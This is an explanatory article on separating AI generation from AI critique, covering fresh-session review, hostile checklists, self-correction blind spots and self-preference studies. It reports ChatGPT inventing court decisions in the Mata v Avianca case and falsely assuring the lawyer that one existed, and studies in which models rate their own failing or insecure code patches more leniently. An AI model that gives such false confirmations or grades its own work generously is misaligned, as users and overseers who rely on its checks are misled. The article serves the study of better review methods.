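# Separating generation from critique in AI-assisted review: fresh sessions, hostile checklists and second models

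## What it means to separate writing from fault-finding

AI-assisted review means using an AI model to look for faults in a piece of work, such as a program, a report or a legal brief. Often an AI model also wrote the work, and the easiest way to review it is then to ask that model, in the same conversation, whether it got everything right. The other way is to look for faults in a separate pass, with its own instructions and sometimes a different model.

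Asking a chatbot to check its own output can fail to expose even invented sources. In 2023, a New York lawyer named Schwartz used ChatGPT to find court decisions supporting the argument that an airline's bankruptcy stops the clock on a claim against it. Six of the decisions it supplied did not exist. When he asked about one of them, *Varghese*, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that two standard legal databases carried it. The transcript in the AI Incident Database shows that the reply opened with an apology and a claim to have double-checked. The check was worthless whether Schwartz asked before or after filing the cases, and the judge counted his incompatible accounts of the timing against him in the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023).

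Teaching slides from UT Austin give a programming example. A user reports that saved data is leaking between customers. The model edits the code, adds a test, runs all the tests and says the fix is correct. The tests pass, but the model based the new one on the same diagnosis as the fix.

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce the text likely to come next. The prompt is the text a user gives it. A session is one continuous exchange, all of which the model can read while it answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, this includes every message, every file the model has opened and the output of every command, according to Anthropic's *best practices*. A new session starts without this history. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training, like the large and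 small versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

### Four steps and three choices

Separate review has four steps. First, a model, called the generator in this role, drafts the work. Next, a critic, which is a pass whose only task is to find faults, reads the draft and lists what it finds. A person or program then checks which of the listed faults are real, and finally the draft is revised.

Schwartz's brief shows what each step would have done. A critic might have claimed that the citation given for *Varghese* belongs to another case. That finding would be only a claim until someone checked it by opening the law report at that citation, where a different case does appear. Revision would then mean striking *Varghese* from the brief. The check matters because the critic could just as easily have challenged one of the genuine decisions that ChatGPT had also supplied, and without a check the lawyer would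 have struck that too.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a similar protocol with four phases: production, export, review and integration. Export means carrying over the finished text without the conversation. The protocol has no separate phase for checking findings, which looks like a gap given how many findings missed in Song's own experiment.

Anyone who sets up a critic has to decide what it sees, what it is told and which model it is.

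The first choice is what the reviewer sees. Song compared four versions using a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer received one of the following: the whole conversation that produced the work, that conversation plus an earlier review, the work and the original request, or the work alone. The last version is a fresh-session review, which is tried because models often miss faults in their own work. A second set of UT Austin slides describes the new context as "not automatically smarter", only free of the builder's explanation.

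The critic's instructions can range from a mild question about whether anything is missing to a hostile checklist, which tells the critic to presume faults and check the work against each listed item. But Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

As for the model, the critic can be the generator again, a relative from the same family, or a model from another developer, which makes it a cross-model review. (Developers can also train a model specially for the job.)

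The session, the instructions and the model can each be changed independently. A user can give a hostile checklist to the same model in the old session, or paste the entire conversation into another model and politely ask what it thinks. In practice the three tend to change together, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Someone who takes a draft from one chatbot to another has usually changed the model and dropped the conversation, and may have reworded the request as well. If the second chatbot finds more problems, any of the three changes could be the reason.

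### Counting what a critic finds

Suppose a report contains five faults. A critic returns six findings, of which three name real faults and three are false alarms. Precision is the share of findings that are real: three out of six, or 50%. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic found: three out of five, or 60%. F1 combines the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

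F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An ordinary average would overrate a critic that objects to everything. For example, if five sentences in a hundred-sentence report are wrong, a critic that flags all hundred has 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average is 52.5%, while F1 is under 10%.

Real scores can fall well below the worked case. Song planted five errors in each of thirty programs, documents and scripts. The reviewer that saw only the work returned an average of 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Averaged over individual reviews, precision was 31.5%, recall 27.1% and F1 28.6%, so these figures do not follow exactly from the counts. The precision figure is probably slightly too low, because the scoring accepted a finding only if it matched a planted error in place and wording. Genuine mistakes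 that nobody had planted therefore counted as false alarms.

Some critics, called verifiers, return only a verdict of correct or incorrect instead of a list of faults. When a verifier marks correct work as incorrect, the error is called a false rejection, the counterpart of a false alarm.

### Is checking easier than writing?

The case for a critic rests partly on the idea that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. Sudoku makes this plausible, since checking a finished grid only means confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, while filling an empty one takes search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any checker can serve as a solver by testing candidates until one passes, so the two jobs differ in how much searching they take. Whether a clever enough method could always avoid that search is the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved.

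Even when a task is easier to check than to do, a given model may still be bad at checking it. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues (a different Song) had models solve small four-by-four sudokus many times over, judge their own solutions, and keep the ones they rated well. The largest model in the Qwen-2 family was right in about 9% of attempts, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. The researchers guess that most models had seen worked checks of mathematics in training but not of sudoku, though they admit this explanation is after the fact.

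A model that can check an answer does not necessarily do so. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how much work it takes to check a supplied answer compared with generating one. Arithmetic takes about the same work either way, since checking a sum mostly means doing it again. Logic puzzles with many constraints take far less work to check than to solve, yet twelve models still adopted the supplied answer on those puzzles at rates between 0.93 and 1.00.

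The argument is harder to apply to facts. To judge from memory whether *Varghese* is a real decision, a model needs much the same knowledge as it would need to name a real decision, so checking saves no search. On 3,610 trivia questions, Song and colleagues found that self-checking raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly without it.

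Newer work complicates this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed a similar pattern with the scores of basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score half the time when asked outright, but it accepted the true score 80% of the time when shown it and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Neither ability was much use on poorly recorded facts, such as old lottery numbers.

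The two results can be reconciled. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, whereas the experimenters supplied the false scores in the basketball test. Whatever leads a model to give a wrong answer also makes it harder for the model to reject that answer on review, and this handicap doesn't apply to someone else's errors. The models were also developed more than a year apart. Even so, Davidson and colleagues found a weakness that matters for any critic working from memory. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new version when asked but still confirmed the old one as well. Such a critic could therefore miss an out-of-date claim.

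The most direct test of self-judgement, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. It sampled several answers from a model, asked the same model to pick the best, and compared that pick with one drawn at random. In 54 of 56 experiments across mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following, the model's pick had no statistically reliable advantage over the random one. The strongest models did show small gains on nearly every task, and all the models tested are now old, so the results are better evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024 than about a permanent limit.

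Noticing that a report omits something is more a task of production than of checking, because the critic has to work out what should have been there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging an item already presented from writing out the full standard from scratch. The first Song's figures fit this distinction. The reviewer that saw only the work caught 48% of the planted factual errors but 19% of the planted omissions. Song did not test that difference for significance, but it is large.

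### Where the arrangement comes from

Separating writing from fault-finding is much older than language models. Scientific journals send papers to reviewers who did not run the experiment. In software, Fagan's classic *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a procedure IBM had been using for about three years.

Fagan's inspections have five steps. The team hears an overview of the program, each member studies it alone, the team meets to inspect it, the programmer reworks it, and a moderator makes sure that every problem is resolved. The purpose of the meeting is "just to find errors!", and the team may not look for solutions there, because Fagan thought that a team works best with one objective at a time. Inspectors prepare with checklists of clues, since experience at IBM had shown that people need teaching or prompting to find errors well.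 If rework changes more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

In Fagan's inspections at IBM, the programmer usually sat in the meeting and talked the others through the code, though the moderator preferably came from an unrelated project. IBM therefore separated finding faults from fixing them, but only partly separated the people involved. The meeting itself may have been unnecessary. A later article in Communications of the ACM reported that several studies had examined whether inspectors need to meet at all, and that their conclusions were "no" or "probably not".

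Fagan also measured recall, under the name "error detection efficiency". Recall is hard to measure on real work because nobody knows how many faults there are. Song avoided this problem by planting faults, while Fagan waited to see whether more appeared in use. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program found 38 errors per thousand statements, testing by the programmers found 8 more, and no others appeared in six months of use. Inspections therefore found 82% of the errors, assuming six months was long enough for any others to appear.

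*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of this separation for language models. It uses one model with three prompts. The first is for a draft, the second for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change, and the third for a new draft based on that feedback. The cycle of feedback and revision repeats up to four times. Nothing independently checks the feedback before the model acts on it.

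Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference or coverage, such as writing a more engaging reply or fitting thirty required words into a sentence. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) objects that all the prompts are designed to elicit some desirable property, not to verify that an output is correct. That is fair for most of the tasks. The exception was mathematics, where the measure was the share of problems solved and the method gained at most 0.2 points.

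The feedback explains why. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT judged its own work "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so most of the wrong answers must have passed. When Madaan and colleagues used an outside source to check whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. The model could correct some of its mistakes once they had been identified for it.

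## Why a model misses its own faults, and what a fresh session changes

In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved almost all of its own answers to math problems, but it corrected some of the wrong ones once an outside source marked them wrong. Researchers have offered four explanations for misses like these, and each can be tested in a different way.

- The model may not know any better. If it has the wrong year for a treaty, it will accept the wrong year from anyone. The test is to present the same error as someone else's. A model that objects to it there had the knowledge all along.
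- The earlier conversation may anchor the model, so that its first answer and the reasons it gave pull its later judgements towards them. The test is to keep the work and remove the conversation.
- The model may go easier on work that carries some sign of being its own. The test is to hold the work fixed and change only the sign.
- The model may prefer text that resembles what it would have written, whoever wrote it. The test is to hide the author, strip out the style and see if the preference survives.

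A fresh session removes the conversation and the signs of authorship, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge and the same taste in prose or code.

### Early results on self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to reconsider their own reasoning without outside feedback. Accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell. *AhaPro* (2026), summarising this work, notes that models may even revise correct answers. Accuracy falls only when a model changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so these models were poor at identifying which answers were wrong.

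According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), Tyen and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to finding the error. Their models could repair an error when shown where it was, but could not find it on their own.

Results from later studies are less clear-cut. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures error detection separately from the other abilities self-correction needs. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a strong model avoids shallow mistakes, so the ones it still makes are deeper. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models were less accurate when their self-correction was longer, though hard problems could cause both.

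None of these results shows whether a model fails to correct its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the error or because it could but doesn't check.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models with the same error in two places. Software that sends a conversation to a model labels each message as the user's or the model's. In one version of the test, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3.", and the model replies. In the other version, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. Tsui supplied the error both times, and only the label differs.

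The errors came in three sets. One had 286 trivial questions like the sum above. Another had 1,313 school mathematics problems, with mistakes that GPT-4.1 had worked into the solutions. The last had 448 solutions containing genuine errors by language models. Tsui scored how often a model reached the right final answer despite the error, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

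Claude Sonnet 4 makes a good example. On the trivial questions it recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Across 14 open models the average was 64.5%. (These were ordinary models. Reasoning models, which already check themselves while solving, had a small blind spot or none.)

Lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the same model corrects the same error when it comes from a user. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the school problems, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% the models reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" contains no mathematics, so the models must already have been able to make the correction. But the word does hint at a mistake, and every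 answer in the test was wrong. The result therefore doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which was the problem Huang and colleagues had found.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models tend to write error-free ones, and the typical example in several widely used training sets contains no words of self-correction. Examples produced by reasoning models contain many. Tsui trained a small Llama model further on 5,306 of these examples, and its blind spot fell by 76%. On the school problems, it recovered from 36% of the errors in its own reply, up from 2%. Over 98% of the new examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they are very unlikely to have taught it the mathematics it needed.

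Tsui also compared two small models' activations, the numbers that represent the text, at the point of the error in the two versions of the test. The average difference gives a direction in which to push the activations. Pushing the Llama model towards the "user's message" state raised its recovery rate on the school problems from 2% to as much as 31%, while an equally strong push in a random direction left it at about 3%. Adding "Wait" barely moves the model in this direction, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to trigger the same ability.

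All this makes a strong case that models have an ability they do not use. But the 64.5% describes errors that Tsui planted, many of them easy, and it does not mean that a fresh session would catch two thirds of what a model gets wrong. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models recovered from between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to correct the rest. The test as Tsui illustrates it contains no request to look for faults, so a critic with proper instructions might do better. Even so, these low rates are a reason to doubt that a fresh session will fix everything.

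In a related test, Chen and colleagues inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's private working and asked it to audit its reasoning. In some versions they also put an exact copy of the false step in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. A response counted as a success only if it named the false step and rejected it. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on none of 30 arithmetic problems with the audit request alone, but on 87% of them when the copy was in the memory block. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and task showed a significant gain, of between 23 and 93 percentage points.

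A second copy of the false step might help only by drawing the model's attention to the right line. To test this, the researchers repeated the step inside the model's own working instead, and the gain was under 7 points. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help.

The final answers hardly changed, however. The models often worked out the correct result without mentioning the false step, so the label mostly affected whether they reported the fault. That difference matters more in review, where the critic's job is to report faults, than to someone who only wants the answer. The samples were small, and the researchers had picked problems on which the model let the false step stand when nobody asked for an audit, so the gains on ordinary work are probably smaller.

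The protection a fresh session gives is also easy to lose. In one test, a model adopted a false claim 83% of the time when it came from the model's own working, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat the memory block as true and not to verify it raised adoption of the outside claim to 70%. A user who pastes a draft into a new session and says it has already been checked may lose much of the benefit.

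### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way models produce text. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step t it has an internal state h_t, which is a long list of numbers. The matrix J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} measures how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives F_T, which measures how a small change early on alters the final state.

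The theory depends on the spectral radius of F_T, written ρ, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, it is the factor by which F_T stretches or shrinks a disturbance when applied again and again. Below 1, the disturbance dies away. The main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. An error then persists in the state and makes the wrong continuation look at least as likely as the right one. A second theorem covers words like "Wait". It gives each word a sensitivity κ between 0 and 1, meaning the relative size of the jolt that the word gives to the state, and holds that the word sets off self-correction when

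κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

But this threshold is zero or negative wherever the blind spot exists. At ρ = 1.5 it is −0.2, so any word that disturbs the state at all should work. The theorem therefore cannot explain why Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait". The threshold is positive only when ρ is below 1, and there, by the main theorem, the model has no blind spot. The proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold but then concludes that it must be above it.

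A more basic problem is that the proof of the main theorem does not match Tsui's experiment. The proof assumes that an outside error reaches the model as fixed text, while an internal one arises as a disturbance in the model's state, but Tsui inserted both as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions come close to the measured blind spots, but a good fit would not fix the derivation. The idea that errors persist in a model's state may still be right, but Tsui's explanation has better support for now because changing the training data did change the behaviour.

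### Signs of authorship

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests how models review a whole piece of work, which is closer to ordinary practice than spotting one planted statement. Models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated each patch for correctness on a scale from 0 to 10. In the neutral version, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, the same patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

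The models rated patches more highly when the patches appeared as the models' own work, and this mostly raised the scores of patches that failed the software's tests. A randomly chosen working patch outscored a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time in the new conversation, 92% when each patch was the previous reply, and 89% when the model rated each patch in the same reply that contained it. In one test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

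Telling the model who wrote the patch had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues presented the patch in a new conversation and varied only the statement of authorship. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point across the three conditions. The patch's place in the conversation mattered more, mainly when the model had written the patch itself. When the researchers put another model's patch in the same place, the ratings were inflated much less, and often not at all.

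That last result seems to conflict with Tsui's, where models failed to correct planted errors they had not made themselves. The tasks may explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues asked models to score a whole patch. Tsui's models, like those of Chen and colleagues, had to pick out one statement in their own text and contradict it, which may be harder regardless of who wrote the statement.

A label alone can affect a model's scores when quality is a matter of opinion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, then score the selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no new text, so style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. The researchers labelled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely.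 The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the model's own, whether or not the label was true.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because a shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale and one of up to half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 are both small. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, overall scores moved by only 0.2 points out of 10, and feasibility scores moved in the opposite direction. Eight of the ten models also scored selections lower when they were labelled as another model's work than when they had no label. Someone who wants a harsher critic could use such a label, but a lower score doesn't show that the critic has found a fault.

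Not telling the model who wrote the work is an easy precaution. Moving the work out of the model's own reply matters more, and a new session does this automatically.

### A taste for familiar text

A model might still prefer its own style even when the author is hidden. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that language models acting as judges rated their own summaries above others' even when people saw no difference in quality. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, and training models to recognise their own text made them favour it more. Other researchers proposed a simpler explanation, that judges prefer text they find predictable, which includes their own output.

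In code, much of a model's apparent preference for its own work may be a preference for surface style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to choose the better of two short, unlabelled Python programs for the same task, one their own and one a rival's. Other models judged the same pairs for comparison. Only one of the four pairings showed clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, a neutral judge, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time, a gap of 11.8 points.

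Claude writes more documentation than DeepSeek and tended to choose the documented program even when neither program was its own. So Barkhordar and Thapa removed the comments and other notes and gave the variables neutral names, without changing how the programs worked. The gap fell to −1.1 points.

The models were also bad at recognising their own code. When five models were shown a single program and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When shown two programs, most of them tended to claim the longer one. A simple classifier trained for the purpose could still tell most of the code's authors apart after the clean-up, so the code contained clues that the models failed to use. Their poor recognition helps when reviewing code in a fresh session, because without the earlier conversation the model has little way of knowing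 that it wrote the code.

That study doesn't settle the matter, however. Most of its models were small or fast versions, the programs were only a few lines long, and the judges had instructions to ignore comments and formatting. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on a programming benchmark, judges still favoured their own output over text that was equally predictable to them, and that the bias was stronger when they recognised the output.

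*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a starker result in medicine. Eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor telling the judges who wrote them explained this.

However, Chae and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared in their story test once they controlled for the quality of each selection and how generous each judge was. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer is better. The bias probably varies by task, and studies that don't control for quality overstate it.

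In these studies, a judge scores answers or chooses between them, so the results don't directly measure how much this preference affects finding faults. A critic can favor its own style and still notice that a date is wrong. The risk is greater with faults of style or approach, such as a muddled explanation that follows the model's own habits.

### What the fresh reviewer receives

The protocol Song tested needs no special software. The user pastes the finished work into a new session, without the earlier conversation, and asks for a review. Song asked the model to check whether the facts are right, whether the work contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it and whether anything important is missing. For each fault, the model gives its location, a description, its type, its severity and a suggested fix. The user can then revise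 the work in either session.

Song estimates that the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens, instead of the 50,000 or more that accumulate in a working session. This saves money and may also improve the review, since Song cites research in which 18 models did worse as their input grew longer. A long conversation could therefore harm a review in two ways, by anchoring the model and by surrounding the work with other text. Testing a reviewer with an irrelevant conversation of the same length would show which matters more, but Song did not do this.

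A fresh session may also lack information from the earlier conversation that a reviewer needs, for instance that the program has to run on an old server or that the audience has already heard the basic explanation. Without that information, the reviewer cannot notice that the work ignores it.

### Song's experiment

The thirty pieces in Song's experiment were ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and written by the model that later reviewed them. The experiment used 150 planted errors, including one in each piece for every point in the review request. For example, a program that counts business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited OpenAI with a software standard that Anthropic had created. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of the four conditions.

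| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work alone (fresh session) | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| The whole conversation (one same-session review) | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| The conversation and an earlier review (repeated same-session review) | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

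The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Its significance tests used only the first run, which the last column shows was unusual. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run and well below that in every later run. In the second run, a single same-session review did better than the fresh session.

Song later found a second problem when rechecking the records. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song could no longer confirm that they were the model's real output, and excluded the run. That run had the condition's lowest F1, 19.4%, so excluding it raised the condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1%.

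Song then averaged the remaining runs and tested again. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The fresh session's advantage over the repeated same-session review was still significant (p = 0.004). Its advantage over a reviewer who also saw the original request narrowly missed that threshold (p = 0.057). Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be luck (p = 0.26). All three comparisons would be significant if the doubtful run were included, so the broadest claim in the first version had depended on records that nobody can verify.

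Asking for another review in the same session produced more false alarms and found no more real faults, so someone who wants a second review should get it in a new session. This evidence doesn't settle whether a review in a new session is better than a single review in the old one.

The surviving result also has a flaw, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English. The repeated review and the fresh one therefore differed in language as well as in what the reviewers saw. English may have helped the fresh reviewers, since models tend to have more English in their training. But the scoring compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some matches. Song says the direction of the effect is uncertain.

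Song's same-session reviewers may have received the conversation as pasted text, because the tool used for every review opens a new session each time. If so, the work would not have appeared as the model's own reply, leaving little chance for the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. That could explain why a single same-session review did so well. Khullar and colleagues give better evidence for moving work to a new session, though they measured ratings of patches, while Song counted faults.

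The reviewer that saw the original request found 13% of the planted omissions, against 19% for the one that saw only the work. This is puzzling, because knowing what the user wanted should make omissions easier to spot. Song suggests that any trace of the production context may anchor the model, but the scores varied so much from run to run that chance is just as good an explanation.

Reviews found fewer than 30% of the planted errors in each of the four conditions. Older work also suggests that removing the earlier conversation is not enough to make a model a good reviewer. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave eight models only a task description and a function to judge. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted half of the wrong functions as correct. Today's models are far better at code, but a fresh session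 still doesn't give a model knowledge it lacked.

A fresh session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper and found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that disagreed with the tables. Another session then focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which the first review had missed. The first published version still credited Tsui with a finding that the blind spot rises from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks get harder. Song discovered that those figures do not appear in Tsui's paper by checking every citation against its source.

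## Hostile instructions and checklists for the same model

A user with only one model can change the critic's instructions as well as start a fresh session. Song's reviewers worked from a short, mild request and found fewer than 30% of the planted errors, so better instructions could raise that rate substantially.

### Bare requests and hostile roles

The simplest critic is a model that gets the work with a one-sentence request for a review and returns an open-ended list of findings. Because the request doesn't specify what to check, the findings depend heavily on what the model tends to look for. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Some errors were in the mathematics, numbers or citations, and others were general faults, such as an abstract that contradicted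 the paper. They gave three models the same one-sentence request for a journal referee's report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

Small changes to the request can help. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) found that asking a model for a list of issues worked better than asking for the main one.

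A hostile role tells the model to presume the work is faulty, as in "assume this is broken and show where". This leaves the form of the output unchanged but is meant to make the model look harder before approving anything. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested a mild version of this presumption on six models, using 123 passages with known grammatical errors. One prompt read "Does this text have errors?", while another stated that the text had errors and told the model to find them. The second wording reliably raised the number of reported errors for only two of the six models, and by only about 0.6 errors per passage.

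Stating a number had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage had either two more errors than it did or two fewer. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported only one of them when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and added five that didn't exist, including four stray spaces. A demand for "at least ten problems" would probably have a similar effect, so a hostile prompt shouldn't set a quota.

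A hostile role does not guarantee a sceptical review. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents (models working with tools) unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library had a particular security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Research on people also gives some reason to doubt the value of assigned hostility. A devil's advocate argues against a group's view because they were assigned to, while a sincere dissenter believes the objection. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment comparing the two. Participants decided how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of their group. The dissenter made the same arguments in both conditions, and only the reason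 for the dissent differed.

An earlier study had suggested that devil's advocates mostly lead people to reinforce the view they already hold. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three.

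Assigned dissent may still have some use. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others used dialectic inquiry, in which members argue for a rival plan. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. Because both methods assign the dissent, the study doesn't show how either compares with sincere objection.

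This research is only a loose guide to AI review, because Nemeth and her colleagues measured how dissent affects other people's thinking, whereas a critic's job is to find faults. A role-played objection can still be correct, and a reviewer can check it the same way no matter who raised it.

### A fixed checklist

A fixed checklist replaces the general order with particular questions, much as IBM gave its inspectors lists of clues. The critic returns an answer to each question, preferably with the words that support it. Suppose a draft report contains this paragraph:

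> The library handed out its questionnaire on Sunday afternoons. Of those who replied, 62% were satisfied with the library, 23% were dissatisfied and the remaining 25% had no opinion. Last year, before the library began opening on Sundays, 51% were satisfied. Sunday opening has made members happier.

A short hostile checklist might begin with "Assume this paragraph is faulty. Answer every question and quote the words that support your answer," followed by four questions.

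| Question | Correct answer | Fault caught |
|---|---|---|
| Do percentages that make up a whole add up to 100? | No: 62 + 23 + 25 = 110 | Wrong percentage |
| Does the paragraph say how many people replied? | No | Missing sample size |
| Does each causal claim rest on more than a before-and-after comparison? | No | Unsupported causal claim |
| Does every comparison give both figures? | Yes: 51% and 62% | None |

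The checklist has no question about who received the questionnaire. The library gave it only to people who had come in on a Sunday, and they are more likely than other members to approve of Sunday opening. Although this information is in the paragraph, a critic that only works through the list will miss the problem. A question about how the library chose its respondents would catch it, but the author of the checklist has to think of that in advance. Ending the list with an open question about what else is wrong is an easy safeguard.

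The first question is also limited, because the sum shows that a figure is wrong but not which one. The 25% may be a slip for 15%, or the 62% for 52%, and only the survey data can show which.

A question that mechanical doesn't need a language model. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a model with one general prompt found 11 of 27 faults planted in medical manuscripts, while purpose-built programs found all 27. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of the faults were in code or bibliography entries that a reader of the prose could hardly see.

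### Detailed instructions against open requests

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their reviewers a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions for checking each kind of error. The prompt is closer to an operating manual than a checklist, but the results show how much instructions alone can change the number of errors caught. The table gives the share of planted errors each reviewer caught with the one-sentence request and with the long prompt.

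| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 73.3% |

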